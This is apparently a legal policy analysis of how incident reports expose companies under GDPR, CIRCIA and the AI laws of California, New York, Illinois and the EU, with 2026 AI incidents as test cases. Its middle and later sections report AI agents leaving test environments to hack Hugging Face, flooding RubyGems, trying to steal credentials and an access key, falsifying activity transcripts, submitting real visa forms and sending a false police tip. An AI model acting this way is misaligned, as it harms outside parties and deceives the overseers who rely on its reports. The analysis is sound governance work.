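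An engineer in Europe can rely on *DB v Consob* to stay silent when a regulator asks questions that might lead to a personal penalty. This helps little if the answers are already in a report on the company's server, because under *Saunders* the right to silence does not cover existing documents. It is less clear how a court would treat a report that the law required an executive to write or sign personally.

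Staying silent about a breach can also carry legal risk. In 2016 hackers stole data on about 57 million Uber users and drivers while a federal agency was investigating an earlier breach at the company. Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, arranged to pay the hackers and concealed the theft from the agency. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing the investigation and concealing a crime, and he received three years' probation. An executive in this position may have to choose between filing a report that helps prove a security failure and committing a crime by staying silent.

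### The German rule on breach notifications

Suppose attackers steal an employee's password at an electricity supplier and copy its customer records. The account had no second login check, which was a security failure. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the supplier must normally notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach, and must describe what happened, the likely consequences and its response. The regulation allows fines of up to €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for either inadequate security or failure to notify. The supplier could therefore be fined for not reporting the breach, but an honest report could help the authority prove that its security was inadequate.

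Under sections 42 and 43 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, authorities may use a breach notification against the notifier, or the notifier's close relatives, in criminal or administrative penalty proceedings only if the notifier consents. Germany's Constitutional Court held in 1997 that the constitutional right against self-incrimination does not cover companies, so the legislature gave companies more protection than the constitution required.

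The restriction is narrow. The authority can still order the supplier to add the login check, because that is not a penalty, and customers can still sue for compensation. The text does not mention the notifier's employees, so an engineer whose mistake appears in the supplier's notification cannot be sure of protection. German lawyers disagree about whether authorities may follow leads from a notification or must find the evidence independently.

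Some doubt that the rule is compatible with EU law. The GDPR requires authorities setting a fine to consider whether the company notified them of the violation. That suggests its drafters expected companies that notify to pay smaller fines, as under EPA's policy, rather than to have their notifications excluded.

Evidence of a violation can easily come from sources other than the company's notification. In 2018, hackers stole and published the passwords and email addresses of about 330,000 users of Knuddels, a German chat service that had stored the passwords unencrypted. The published data was possible evidence of the violation before Knuddels notified its regional authority. Knuddels cooperated and improved its security, and the authority fined it €20,000.

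### CIRCIA

The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) goes further. It will require companies in sectors such as energy, banking and health care to report serious cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing they occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA must review each report immediately and, where it can, send anonymised warnings to others at risk, so the Act requires the agency to use the reports for learning.

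The Act, as set out in the U.S. Code, forbids federal, state and local governments to use information "obtained solely through reporting directly to the Agency" to regulate or penalise a company. It exempts these reports from federal and state public-records laws. It also bars the reports, and any record "created for the sole purpose of preparing, drafting, or submitting such report", from evidence in every trial and regulatory hearing. Because this bar applies to every trial, it should help the engineer who wrote the report as well as the company. Investigators may still use a report to look into crimes arising from the incident, so an inadmissible report can lead them to other evidence.

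A company can lose some of this protection by refusing to cooperate.

| What the company does | What happens to its information |
|---|---|
| Reports on time | The use restriction applies |
| Fails to report, then answers the agency's request | The use restriction still applies |
| Gives no adequate answer within 72 hours and receives a subpoena | The agency may pass what it obtains to prosecutors or regulators, who may use it to punish the company |

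This gives companies a strong reason to answer the agency but a weaker one to report before it asks. The Act sets no fine for missing the 72-hour deadline, and the agency can ask only if it has reason to believe that an incident occurred. A company that expects nobody to notice an attack can wait and still get the same use restriction if the agency does ask. Denmark's aviation law is stricter, because reporters who miss the deadline lose their immunity.

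The use restriction also has an exception. A regulator may use reports filed with CISA for enforcement if it expressly lets companies meet its own reporting rules by filing them. This exception could become important because businesses have asked for fewer overlapping forms, and a company that files one report to satisfy several regulators may lose the restriction's protection.

None of this has been used yet. CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 statutory deadline for completing it. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the final version went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November. On 23 November, Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) described it as still stuck there. Until the rule takes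 effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

### What authorities and plaintiffs can still use

Because of the word "solely", regulators can still penalize a company using evidence from other sources. If the electricity supplier's regulator hears about the attack from a customer, or finds the missing login check during an inspection, it can impose a penalty as if there had been no report. A year after a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, the federal pipeline regulator proposed penalties of nearly $1 million, partly because the operator had not planned properly for restarting the pipeline by hand. The regulator based its case on inspections from 2020, so CIRCIA would not have prevented the penalties.

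A use restriction therefore weakens enforcement least where regulators already inspect, and most where only the company's report would reveal the incident, as with many internal tests of AI agents. In principle, the authority could then demand the underlying logs, but it would have to know that relevant logs existed.

Private plaintiffs can also get around the protection, because CIRCIA covers only records made solely for reporting to CISA. The supplier's draft report would be privileged, but its login records and its engineers' repair notes would not. A consultant's report on the incident would probably not be privileged either if the supplier also wanted it for fixing the system. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give a consultant's report on a data breach to customers who were suing over the breach. The bank had claimed the report was prepared for litigation, but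 the court found that it would have commissioned a similar one anyway.

Rulings like this can affect what companies write down. In a 2023 study, the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and two colleagues interviewed more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others, and found that lawyers often told breach investigators not to write a full report, or not to put recommendations in writing, in case a plaintiff obtained the document. The interviews do not show how often this happens, but they describe a loss of learning that CIRCIA's narrow privilege would do little to prevent. A broader privilege would deny plaintiffs reports that many companies already commission, which was also the problem with the highway privilege.

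### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

An older US law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (separate from the agency called CISA), protects companies that volunteer information about threats. It covers technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a malicious website, and defensive measures. Companies may share these with the government or one another after removing personal information the Act does not allow them to pass on. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) distinguishes this continual exchange, which may prevent an attack, from CIRCIA's occasional reports on attacks that have already happened.

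The Act limits liability for sharing, exempts the information from public-records laws and protects companies from antitrust claims over the exchange. WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025) adds that sharing does not waive any evidentiary privilege and that the government may make only limited use of the information in regulatory enforcement. Companies risk little by sharing this information, because the address of a malicious website, for example, reveals almost nothing about whether a company's own security was poor. The Act is therefore a weaker precedent for confidential incident reports than CIRCIA is.

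The protections have also become unreliable. Congress passed the Act with a ten-year term, then let it lapse from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026. The next extension ran to the end of September. According to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), a law approved on 2 September moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026.

Few people in Congress oppose the protections themselves. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reported that the House version of the annual defence bill would extend them for ten years but the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long extension to include limits on how federal officials deal with social media companies. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack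 reporting*, noted that a federal AI task force has discussed letting operators of critical infrastructure report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Such protection is less useful to a company if it may expire before a lawsuit or investigation begins.

### Whether protection increased reporting

CIRCIA cannot yet provide any evidence, and a count of German breach notifications would not settle the question for the GDPR. Germany's current rule took effect in May 2018, on the same day as the GDPR's much larger fines and broader duty to notify, so any of the three could have caused a rise in notifications.

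The 2015 Act has a longer record. *Cybersecurity* (2025), a summary by GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that policies under the Act had "positively contributed" to sharing, and noted that companies had no readily available way to share threat information before the Act. But this finding covers the Act as a whole, including the automated system the government built for exchanging data. A company may have shared information because the system was useful, because the law protected it, or both.

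Participation in that system later fell, although the legal protections stayed the same. According to an inspector general's report covered by The Record, participants dropped from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and the number of threat indicators shared fell by 93 percent. The inspector general attributed the fall in indicators largely to one federal agency that had stopped contributing over security concerns, and the fall in participants partly to CISA's lack of a plan for recruiting and keeping them. Legal protection was evidently not enough to sustain the exchange without a well-run programme.

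The lapses roughly tested the opposite case, in which the programme continued without the protections. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call in October 2026 that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term extension, though uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or expanding what they shared. This is one person's impression, and the lapses were short enough for companies to expect a renewal. Existing members had also built their systems and agreements while the law protected them, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what a company would do if it had never had protection.

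Congress eventually decided that protected, voluntary sharing was not enough. The Congressional Research Service explains that CIRCIA made reporting compulsory because the government thought it needed a fuller picture of attacks across the country. A company may share the address of a malicious website but still prefer not to tell anyone that attackers got into its systems.

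## What an incident report exposes a frontier AI developer to under state and EU law

CIRCIA makes reporting compulsory and limits how governments and courts can use the reports. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union also require frontier developers to report certain incidents, but their laws contain no comparable limits. These laws keep reports from the public without giving developers immunity, so a regulator, prosecutor or plaintiff who obtains a report can generally use it against the company that filed it.

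An incident from July 2026 is a useful test case. During an internal evaluation, OpenAI models left their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. No one is known to have been injured.

### What developers must report

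The oldest of the three state laws is California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, use the same definition of a critical safety incident. It covers four kinds of event involving a frontier model, which means one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations:

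- Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or alters or copies them, and a death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of the model, causing a death or injury.
- The model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception in a test designed to elicit it does not count.

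A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

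The EU's AI Act has two separate reporting duties. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, the Act's term for the most capable ones. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains that Article 73 reports go to national market surveillance authorities. Both duties apply to *serious incidents*, a term that covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment.

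Developers can show that they comply with Article 55 by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed. Commitment 9 of the Code sets reporting deadlines and adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the list of reportable incidents.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Article 55 and Code | EU Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Same | Same | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | Serious incident involving a high-risk system |
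| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Normally 15 days at most |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | National market surveillance authority |
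| Maximum penalty for not reporting | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Set by national law |
| Public access | Exempt from public-records law | Exempt | Exempt | Confidentiality rules in Article 78 | Confidentiality rules in Article 78 |
| Bar on use in enforcement | None | None | None | None | None |
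| Bar on use in private suits | None | None | None | None | None |
| Bar on use in prosecution | None | None | None | None | None |

"None" means the text doesn't address the point, and other law may still limit how someone can use a report. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three state laws also require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

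The state penalties are small. They apply only to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report but face no fine under these laws for failing to. For a company just above the threshold, California's maximum fine is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. If the company thinks it has a 10 percent chance of getting caught, its expected fine for not reporting is at most $100,000. A report that leads to a lawsuit could easily cost more. The EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million, which gives it a much stronger reason to report.

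### Confidentiality without immunity

SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law. The legislature justified the exemption by finding that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. It did not mention candour, and it did not make the reports inadmissible in court or stop state agencies from acting on them. The Office of Emergency Services may send a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. All three state laws also preserve people's rights and remedies under other laws. As in the Lexington crash case, someone suing the developer can still seek the developer's copy of a report.

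A report can reveal a violation of the law that required it. Under each state law, the attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework, although an incident is not a violation in itself. The framework must cover the risks of using models internally and the developer's response to critical safety incidents. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that two managers will approve any test with safeguards switched off. If it then reports that only one manager approved such a test, it has documented a violation that could cost it $1 million. Concealing this could bring the same penalty, which also applies to misleading statements about how the developer manages catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

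New York lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, describe this as an attempt to soften the effect of liability. The provision preserves a defence, but it does not prevent a lawsuit or stop the report from being used in one.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The AI Office, which receives the reports, is part of the European Commission. The Commission also enforces the rules for general-purpose models, so it can use a report when deciding whether to investigate or fine the developer. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, notes that the Commission does not treat reporting as an admission of wrongdoing. However, the facts in a report can still help to prove a breach.

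California bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who are responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents and who report certain concerns. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or is creating a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and may report this to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Reports to the Office of Emergency Services are not included, though California's general whistleblower law may cover them. The Illinois law has similar rules but does include reports to the state agency that receives incident reports. New York's law has no whistleblower section, so employees there must rely on other laws. These AI-specific protections may not cover an engineer who describes a near miss that broke no rule and posed no catastrophic danger.

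### Was a report due on the Hugging Face incident?

SB 53 was already in force in July 2026, but OpenAI may not have had to report. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary for the legal research group LawAI, point out that three of the four categories require harm on a scale that did not occur. The deception category has three elements, and the incident had to meet them all:

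| Element | Applied to the incident |
|---|---|
| The models used deception against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring | Uncertain in July, when public accounts did not reveal whether the agents had tried to hide their activity |
| This happened outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour | Arguably met, because the test was meant to measure hacking ability on set tasks and not to prompt an attack on a real company |
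| It showed materially increased catastrophic risk | Hardest to meet, because the damage was limited and far from the mass harm the law describes |

Later information strengthens the case on deception. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* reports that some of the agents falsified transcripts of their own activity. But the risk element remains difficult, because almost any gain in an AI model's abilities could be said to increase catastrophic risk a little. Public data also does not confirm that the unreleased model mainly responsible exceeded the 10^26 threshold.

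In Pho (2026), *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, calls the gap a mistake. If the law did apply, OpenAI had to report by 5 August at the latest, because it knew of the incident by 21 July. The report would have had to state only the incident's date, why it qualified, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model.

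No report was due in New York or Illinois, because neither state's law takes effect until 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. If the same breach happened once the laws were in effect, the developer would face the same doubts about the definition but have 72 hours to report instead of California's 15 days. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents the shorter deadline and the duty to report on a reasonable belief as improvements on California's law. These changes would bring some reports sooner, but a developer that reasonably doubted whether catastrophic risk had increased could still conclude that it had nothing to report.

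The two states also differ in who would receive the report. In New York it would go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which must consider passing it to the attorney general. In Illinois the developer would have to send it directly to the attorney general, the only official who can sue for penalties under the law.

OpenAI reported the incident to the EU's AI Office. LawAI doubts that the wording of Article 55 clearly required it to do so, because legislators wrote the definition of a serious incident for AI systems and did not adapt it when they added rules for models. The closest category is serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects, and the incident damaged none.

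The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice, neither of which binds the courts, fill this gap by including serious cybersecurity breaches. Their examples include a model copying itself out of a secure environment, and LawAI infers from this that they cover breaches in which the model is the attacker. If so, OpenAI had five days under the Code to file an initial report after learning that its models were involved.

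The Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market. OpenAI did not intend to release the model behind most of the breach. But it publicly released another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 9 July, after the incident had begun and before Hugging Face's systems were compromised. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement was enough to bring the incident under the Act, and that a report then had to cover the unreleased model too. An incident involving only internal models might not have to be reported.

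Other incidents suggest that OpenAI did not read the duty so broadly. It did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, and some tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain this. The Hugging Face report is also weak evidence that developers will be candid under the EU rules, because OpenAI was publicly acknowledging the same incident.

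Article 73 probably did not apply, since OpenAI was testing general-purpose models and not operating a high-risk system.

### What each reader could do with the report

Suppose all the laws had been in force and applicable, and OpenAI had filed a full account of the Hugging Face incident with every authority.

| Reader | How they could get the report | What they could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| State agency that receives incident reports | From OpenAI | Review it, pass it to other agencies and include it in anonymised annual totals |
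| State attorney general | From OpenAI in Illinois, or from another agency in California and New York | Seek penalties under the AI law, or use it as evidence under another law |
| AI Office | From OpenAI | Demand documents, test the model, or support an order or fine by the Commission |
| Hugging Face | By court order during a lawsuit | Use it to help prove negligence or unauthorised access |
| Shareholder | By court order during a lawsuit | Use it to help prove that directors ignored warnings or the company misled investors |
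| Prosecutor | From another agency or by subpoena | Follow its leads and use it to help prove what the company knew |

Hugging Face could not sue OpenAI merely for failing to file a report. The Illinois General Assembly and the New York State Legislature both ruled out a private right to sue over violations of their AI laws, and California leaves penalties under SB 53 to its attorney general. Hugging Face would need another claim, such as negligence.

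It might also use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, which allows prosecutions and some suits by victims. LawAI thinks there is a plausible argument that the Act covers hacking by AI agents, but courts would have to settle difficult questions about intent and corporate responsibility. A frank report could help answer them. If OpenAI wrote that its engineers had seen similar behaviour before and ran the test anyway, a plaintiff or prosecutor could use that as evidence of recklessness. A one-paragraph report that gave only the date and the outcome would be much less useful as evidence, but also much less useful for preventing future incidents.

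The state laws exclude a fall in the value of shares from property damage, so a loss of market value alone does not trigger the reporting duty. But shareholders can sue under corporate or securities law, and an incident report would help them establish what the company knew and when. California and Illinois also require large developers to show officers and directors, at least once a quarter, what employees have disclosed through an anonymous internal channel. This should help directors learn about hazards, but it also makes it harder for them to claim ignorance later.

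### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did not need an SB 53 report to act against OpenAI. His office began investigating the company in September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, and then served it with an investigative subpoena, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He sued OpenAI on 16 November under state law on unfair and unlawful business practices.

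The complaint uses what OpenAI told the investigators. It alleges that company officials said OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also alleges that the company misled the public and that its poor security made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). A court has not yet ruled on these allegations.

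Engineers need records of earlier incidents to learn what tends to go wrong, but a plaintiff can use the same records to show that the company had warnings. The more instructive a near-miss record is, the more damaging it can be to the company if a similar accident follows. Like other incident counts, the figure of 80 depends on how many tests OpenAI ran and how closely it looked.

California also accuses OpenAI of withholding information. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted messages, and would not describe all the incidents it knew about. Other developers might respond by cooperating fully to avoid an accusation of obstruction, or by recording less so that they have less to disclose. The lawsuit is too recent to show which response will be more common.

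### Near misses outside the laws

The coding agent's blocked attempt to copy files would probably not trigger any of these duties, because it caused no injury or damage. The state laws would require a report only if the agent also deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. In the EU, LawAI wants the Commission to clarify whether near misses count, and argues that they should if they indicate a material increase in systemic risk. The Code already calls for near-miss data, but only in connection with a serious incident.

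A developer that voluntarily reports a near miss may get less protection than one that files a compulsory report. The public-records exemptions in all three states cover reports of critical safety incidents but do not mention other incident reports. A near-miss report sent to the same office would therefore have to qualify for some other exemption, such as one for trade secrets. Volunteering the report would not give the developer immunity either. The US aviation system does the reverse, giving its strongest protections to voluntary reports of incidents that caused no accident.

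A near miss might reach a state agency through one confidential route. Large developers must send summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are also exempt from public-records requests. But LawAI points out that California receives only the assessments a developer chooses to conduct, so a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing its risks less thoroughly.

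Arnold and Llerena describe a related problem in which companies that voluntarily disclose more information attract more scrutiny than those that disclose less. OpenAI's public statement about Hugging Face led outside experts to ask how strong its test environment was and whether there had been earlier warnings. These questions were useful, but a company that had said nothing would not have faced them. The laws do little to offset this disadvantage for near misses, because they neither require everyone to report near misses nor protect those who do.

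### What happens after a report

A state may learn little even from a compulsory report. LaRoche (2026), in the Lawfare article *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, observes that the state laws do not specify what investigation follows a report or what evidence the developer must keep. SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted versions of certain published documents for five years but has no such rule for incident logs. A developer may delete the logs in the ordinary course of business before anyone asks for them. Ordinary litigation rules can require it to preserve evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but not to find out why the incident happened.

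For the Hugging Face incident, Arnold and Llerena wanted to know what instructions and incentives the models had, how long OpenAI took to detect and stop the breach, and how it would make further testing safe. A developer could comply with SB 53 without answering any of these questions, and could choose whether to amend its report when it learned more. New York's law lets the state office consider rules requiring further information after an incident. The Illinois law requires an annual independent audit of large developers from 2028, but the audit checks compliance with the law's framework and transparency rules and doesn't investigate each incident.

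The EU's Code asks for much more. Its signatories commit to explaining the chain of events, analysing the root cause, updating the AI Office every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sending a final report within 60 days after that. They must keep the relevant documents for at least five years. These requirements make the report more useful for learning, but they also give better evidence to the Commission, or to a plaintiff who obtains the developer's copy.

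California intends SB 53 to produce evidence for future policy. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report co-written with Scott Singer and others for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains that under the law the state trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. The report calls this a critical first step but says California still needs to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents and to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI systems. It adds that how officials choose to sort and prioritise incident information will affect the state's risk management for years.

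This approach works only if the state can check what it receives. LawAI found that SB 53 does not authorise the Office of Emergency Services to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report. The office is also not allowed to send an incident report to other developers that might have the same weakness. Its first annual summary, due from 1 January 2027, will contain only anonymised, combined information. A developer therefore takes on the risk of disclosure with little assurance that its competitors will learn from the report.

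### The case for the laws as they stand

The strongest argument for letting authorities and plaintiffs use these reports is that the people an incident harms did not choose the risk. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's decision to run the test. It can investigate its own systems, but only OpenAI has the records of how OpenAI planned and supervised the test. An evidentiary privilege for those records would make it harder for Hugging Face to prove a claim, and a victim with fewer technical skills might be unable to prove one.

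This argument is stronger for the reports that the state laws do compel, because the triggers are narrow. Most of those reports would concern deaths, injuries or damage on an enormous scale, and protecting them would help developers in the cases where victims most need evidence. Protection might also do little to make developers more candid, since deaths and large-scale damage are hard to hide. The exception is the deception category, which can cover events that caused no harm and that only the developer knows about.

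Deterrence is another reason to leave the reports usable, since a developer that knows a court may read about its earlier failures has an incentive to fix them. If California could not use OpenAI's statement about more than 80 losses of control, it could still rely on what Hugging Face and OpenAI published about the July incident. But it would find it harder to show a pattern, and a pattern often distinguishes a warning that a company ignored from an unforeseeable accident. Protecting reports of near misses would have the same drawbacks, even though current laws seldom require developers to file them.

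Legislators also defend the laws as a way to earn public trust. They wrote in SB 53's findings that transparency can advance accountability and trust. Senator Edly-Allen, who sponsored the bill's Illinois counterpart, called for clear expectations of "transparency, accountability and public safety", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. The European Commission likewise counts public trust among the purposes of Article 73, alongside holding providers accountable and spotting dangers soon enough to respond fast. People may struggle to trust a system that lets a company tell the government about a serious failure in secret and avoid all consequences, as Southwest briefly did.

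These arguments do less to justify confidentiality without immunity. The public cannot read the reports, so it must trust agencies that have few powers to investigate. The developer still has reason to fear what an attorney general or a court might do with a detailed account. Developers can meet the state requirements with a few careful sentences, and their lawyers will often have good reason to advise writing no more.

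## US federal policy on AI incidents in October and November 2026

On 8 October 2026, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had filed 20 visa applications on the department's website during testing. Congress has not passed an equivalent of California's SB 53, so no federal statute specified which incidents developers must report. Federal officials first responded by warning developers against late reporting. Five weeks later, they reportedly urged agencies to be more lenient with companies that report.

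### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic had asked the model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that when the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live government site and submitted it. The applications were incomplete, and the department said that it had processed none of them and that its systems were never compromised. On 9 October, Anthropic published an account of this and several other unintended actions, including a false tip that a model had sent to the Philadelphia police.

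| Event | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When Anthropic notified those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | By 8 October | 8 October |
| False police tip | July | Late September | Early October |

*Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) gives the dates of the visa applications but not the date Anthropic discovered them. The State Department learned of the applications at least five weeks after the last one and more than four months after the first, but it is unclear how much of that time passed before Anthropic knew.

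The police tip is a clearer case. The police criticised a delay of roughly two months, but most of it passed before Anthropic had noticed the tip, so the delay is better evidence about Anthropic's monitoring than about its candour.

A reporting deadline that runs from discovery, like California's 15 days, doesn't address this kind of delay, because a developer that reads its logs slowly gets more time. Anthropic would have missed a deadline that ran from the event itself, however quickly it told the police after finding the tip. Such a deadline would push developers to look sooner, but it would also penalise them for problems that careful monitoring had missed. A separate duty to review test logs within a fixed time would address the delay more directly.

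### The White House warning

The White House's Super Intelligence Force responded on 9 October. President Trump had set up the task force in late September, after a series of incidents in which AI models acted outside their developers' control. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders include Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that enforces federal consumer protection law.

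The force said companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and must remedy any harm. It said it would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). According to Aydogan, the force called reporting a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but named no penalty or means of enforcement. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called the statement a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

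A statement by a White House task force does not by itself create a legal duty, which has to come from Congress or from an agency using powers Congress gave it. The administration had been relying on existing liability law instead of new rules, an approach Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent supports. But legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak for the federal government to hold anyone accountable for harm done by AI agents. It is also unsettled how far a developer is responsible when a customer gave the model its instructions.

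The force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that Michael would build a system for developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. The force had declared reporting an obligation six days before it assigned anyone to design this system. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

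### Control incidents and near misses

The next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train and test advanced AI agents. NIST sets technical standards, the NSA is an intelligence agency, and CISA is the cybersecurity agency that will receive reports under CIRCIA.

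According to Hoefer, the practices define a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator set up to limit the task or preserve human oversight. The definition does not require harm to anyone outside the developer. It excludes cases caused primarily by an attacker, such as someone who hides malicious instructions in a web page the agent reads. An event can be both a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, and a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its data is the target.

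A *control near miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The coding agent that found an access key and tried to copy files to an outside server would probably qualify, because the network rule blocked the copy. It might count as a full incident if using the key broke a security policy. Either way, the federal practices cover it, while the state laws probably would not.

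Hoefer thinks the visa applications look much like a control incident, because Anthropic had confined the model to a practice environment but it acted in a real one. A company could argue that 20 incomplete forms were not "significant", but the agencies would learn more if developers read the word more broadly, because the same behaviour could do real damage on a hospital's or bank's website.

Developers who follow the practices preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, reconstruct what the agent did, find the root cause, write a report afterwards and strengthen controls before restarting the system. The practices also provide channels for sharing information about incidents and near misses with the three agencies. The resulting record is far more useful for learning than the short description SB 53 requires. But voluntary guidance cannot create an evidentiary privilege,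 and Hoefer notes that a record this candid could be as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

### The FTC's subpoenas

In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The FTC was using its existing power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices.

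The FTC can therefore seek incident records without an AI safety law. It can also compare them with what a company told customers. If the public statements were more reassuring than the honest accounts written for engineers, the difference may help to show deception. A developer could reduce that risk by promising customers less or by recording fewer incidents.

Ferguson's two roles put developers in an awkward position. He is one of the officials telling companies to report incidents to the government, and he also chairs the FTC, which is investigating two of them. The FTC could have asked for the same records without the task force, but a developer deciding how much to write would be unlikely to treat the task force and the FTC as separate.

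### The meeting of 12 November

The task force met again on 12 November. Accounts of the meeting agree that officials discussed protecting companies that report, but differ on which companies.

*Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (Express Tribune, 2026) is a Reuters report based on an official statement. According to the report, Michael described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. Officials separately discussed how to encourage operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to share details of vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences.

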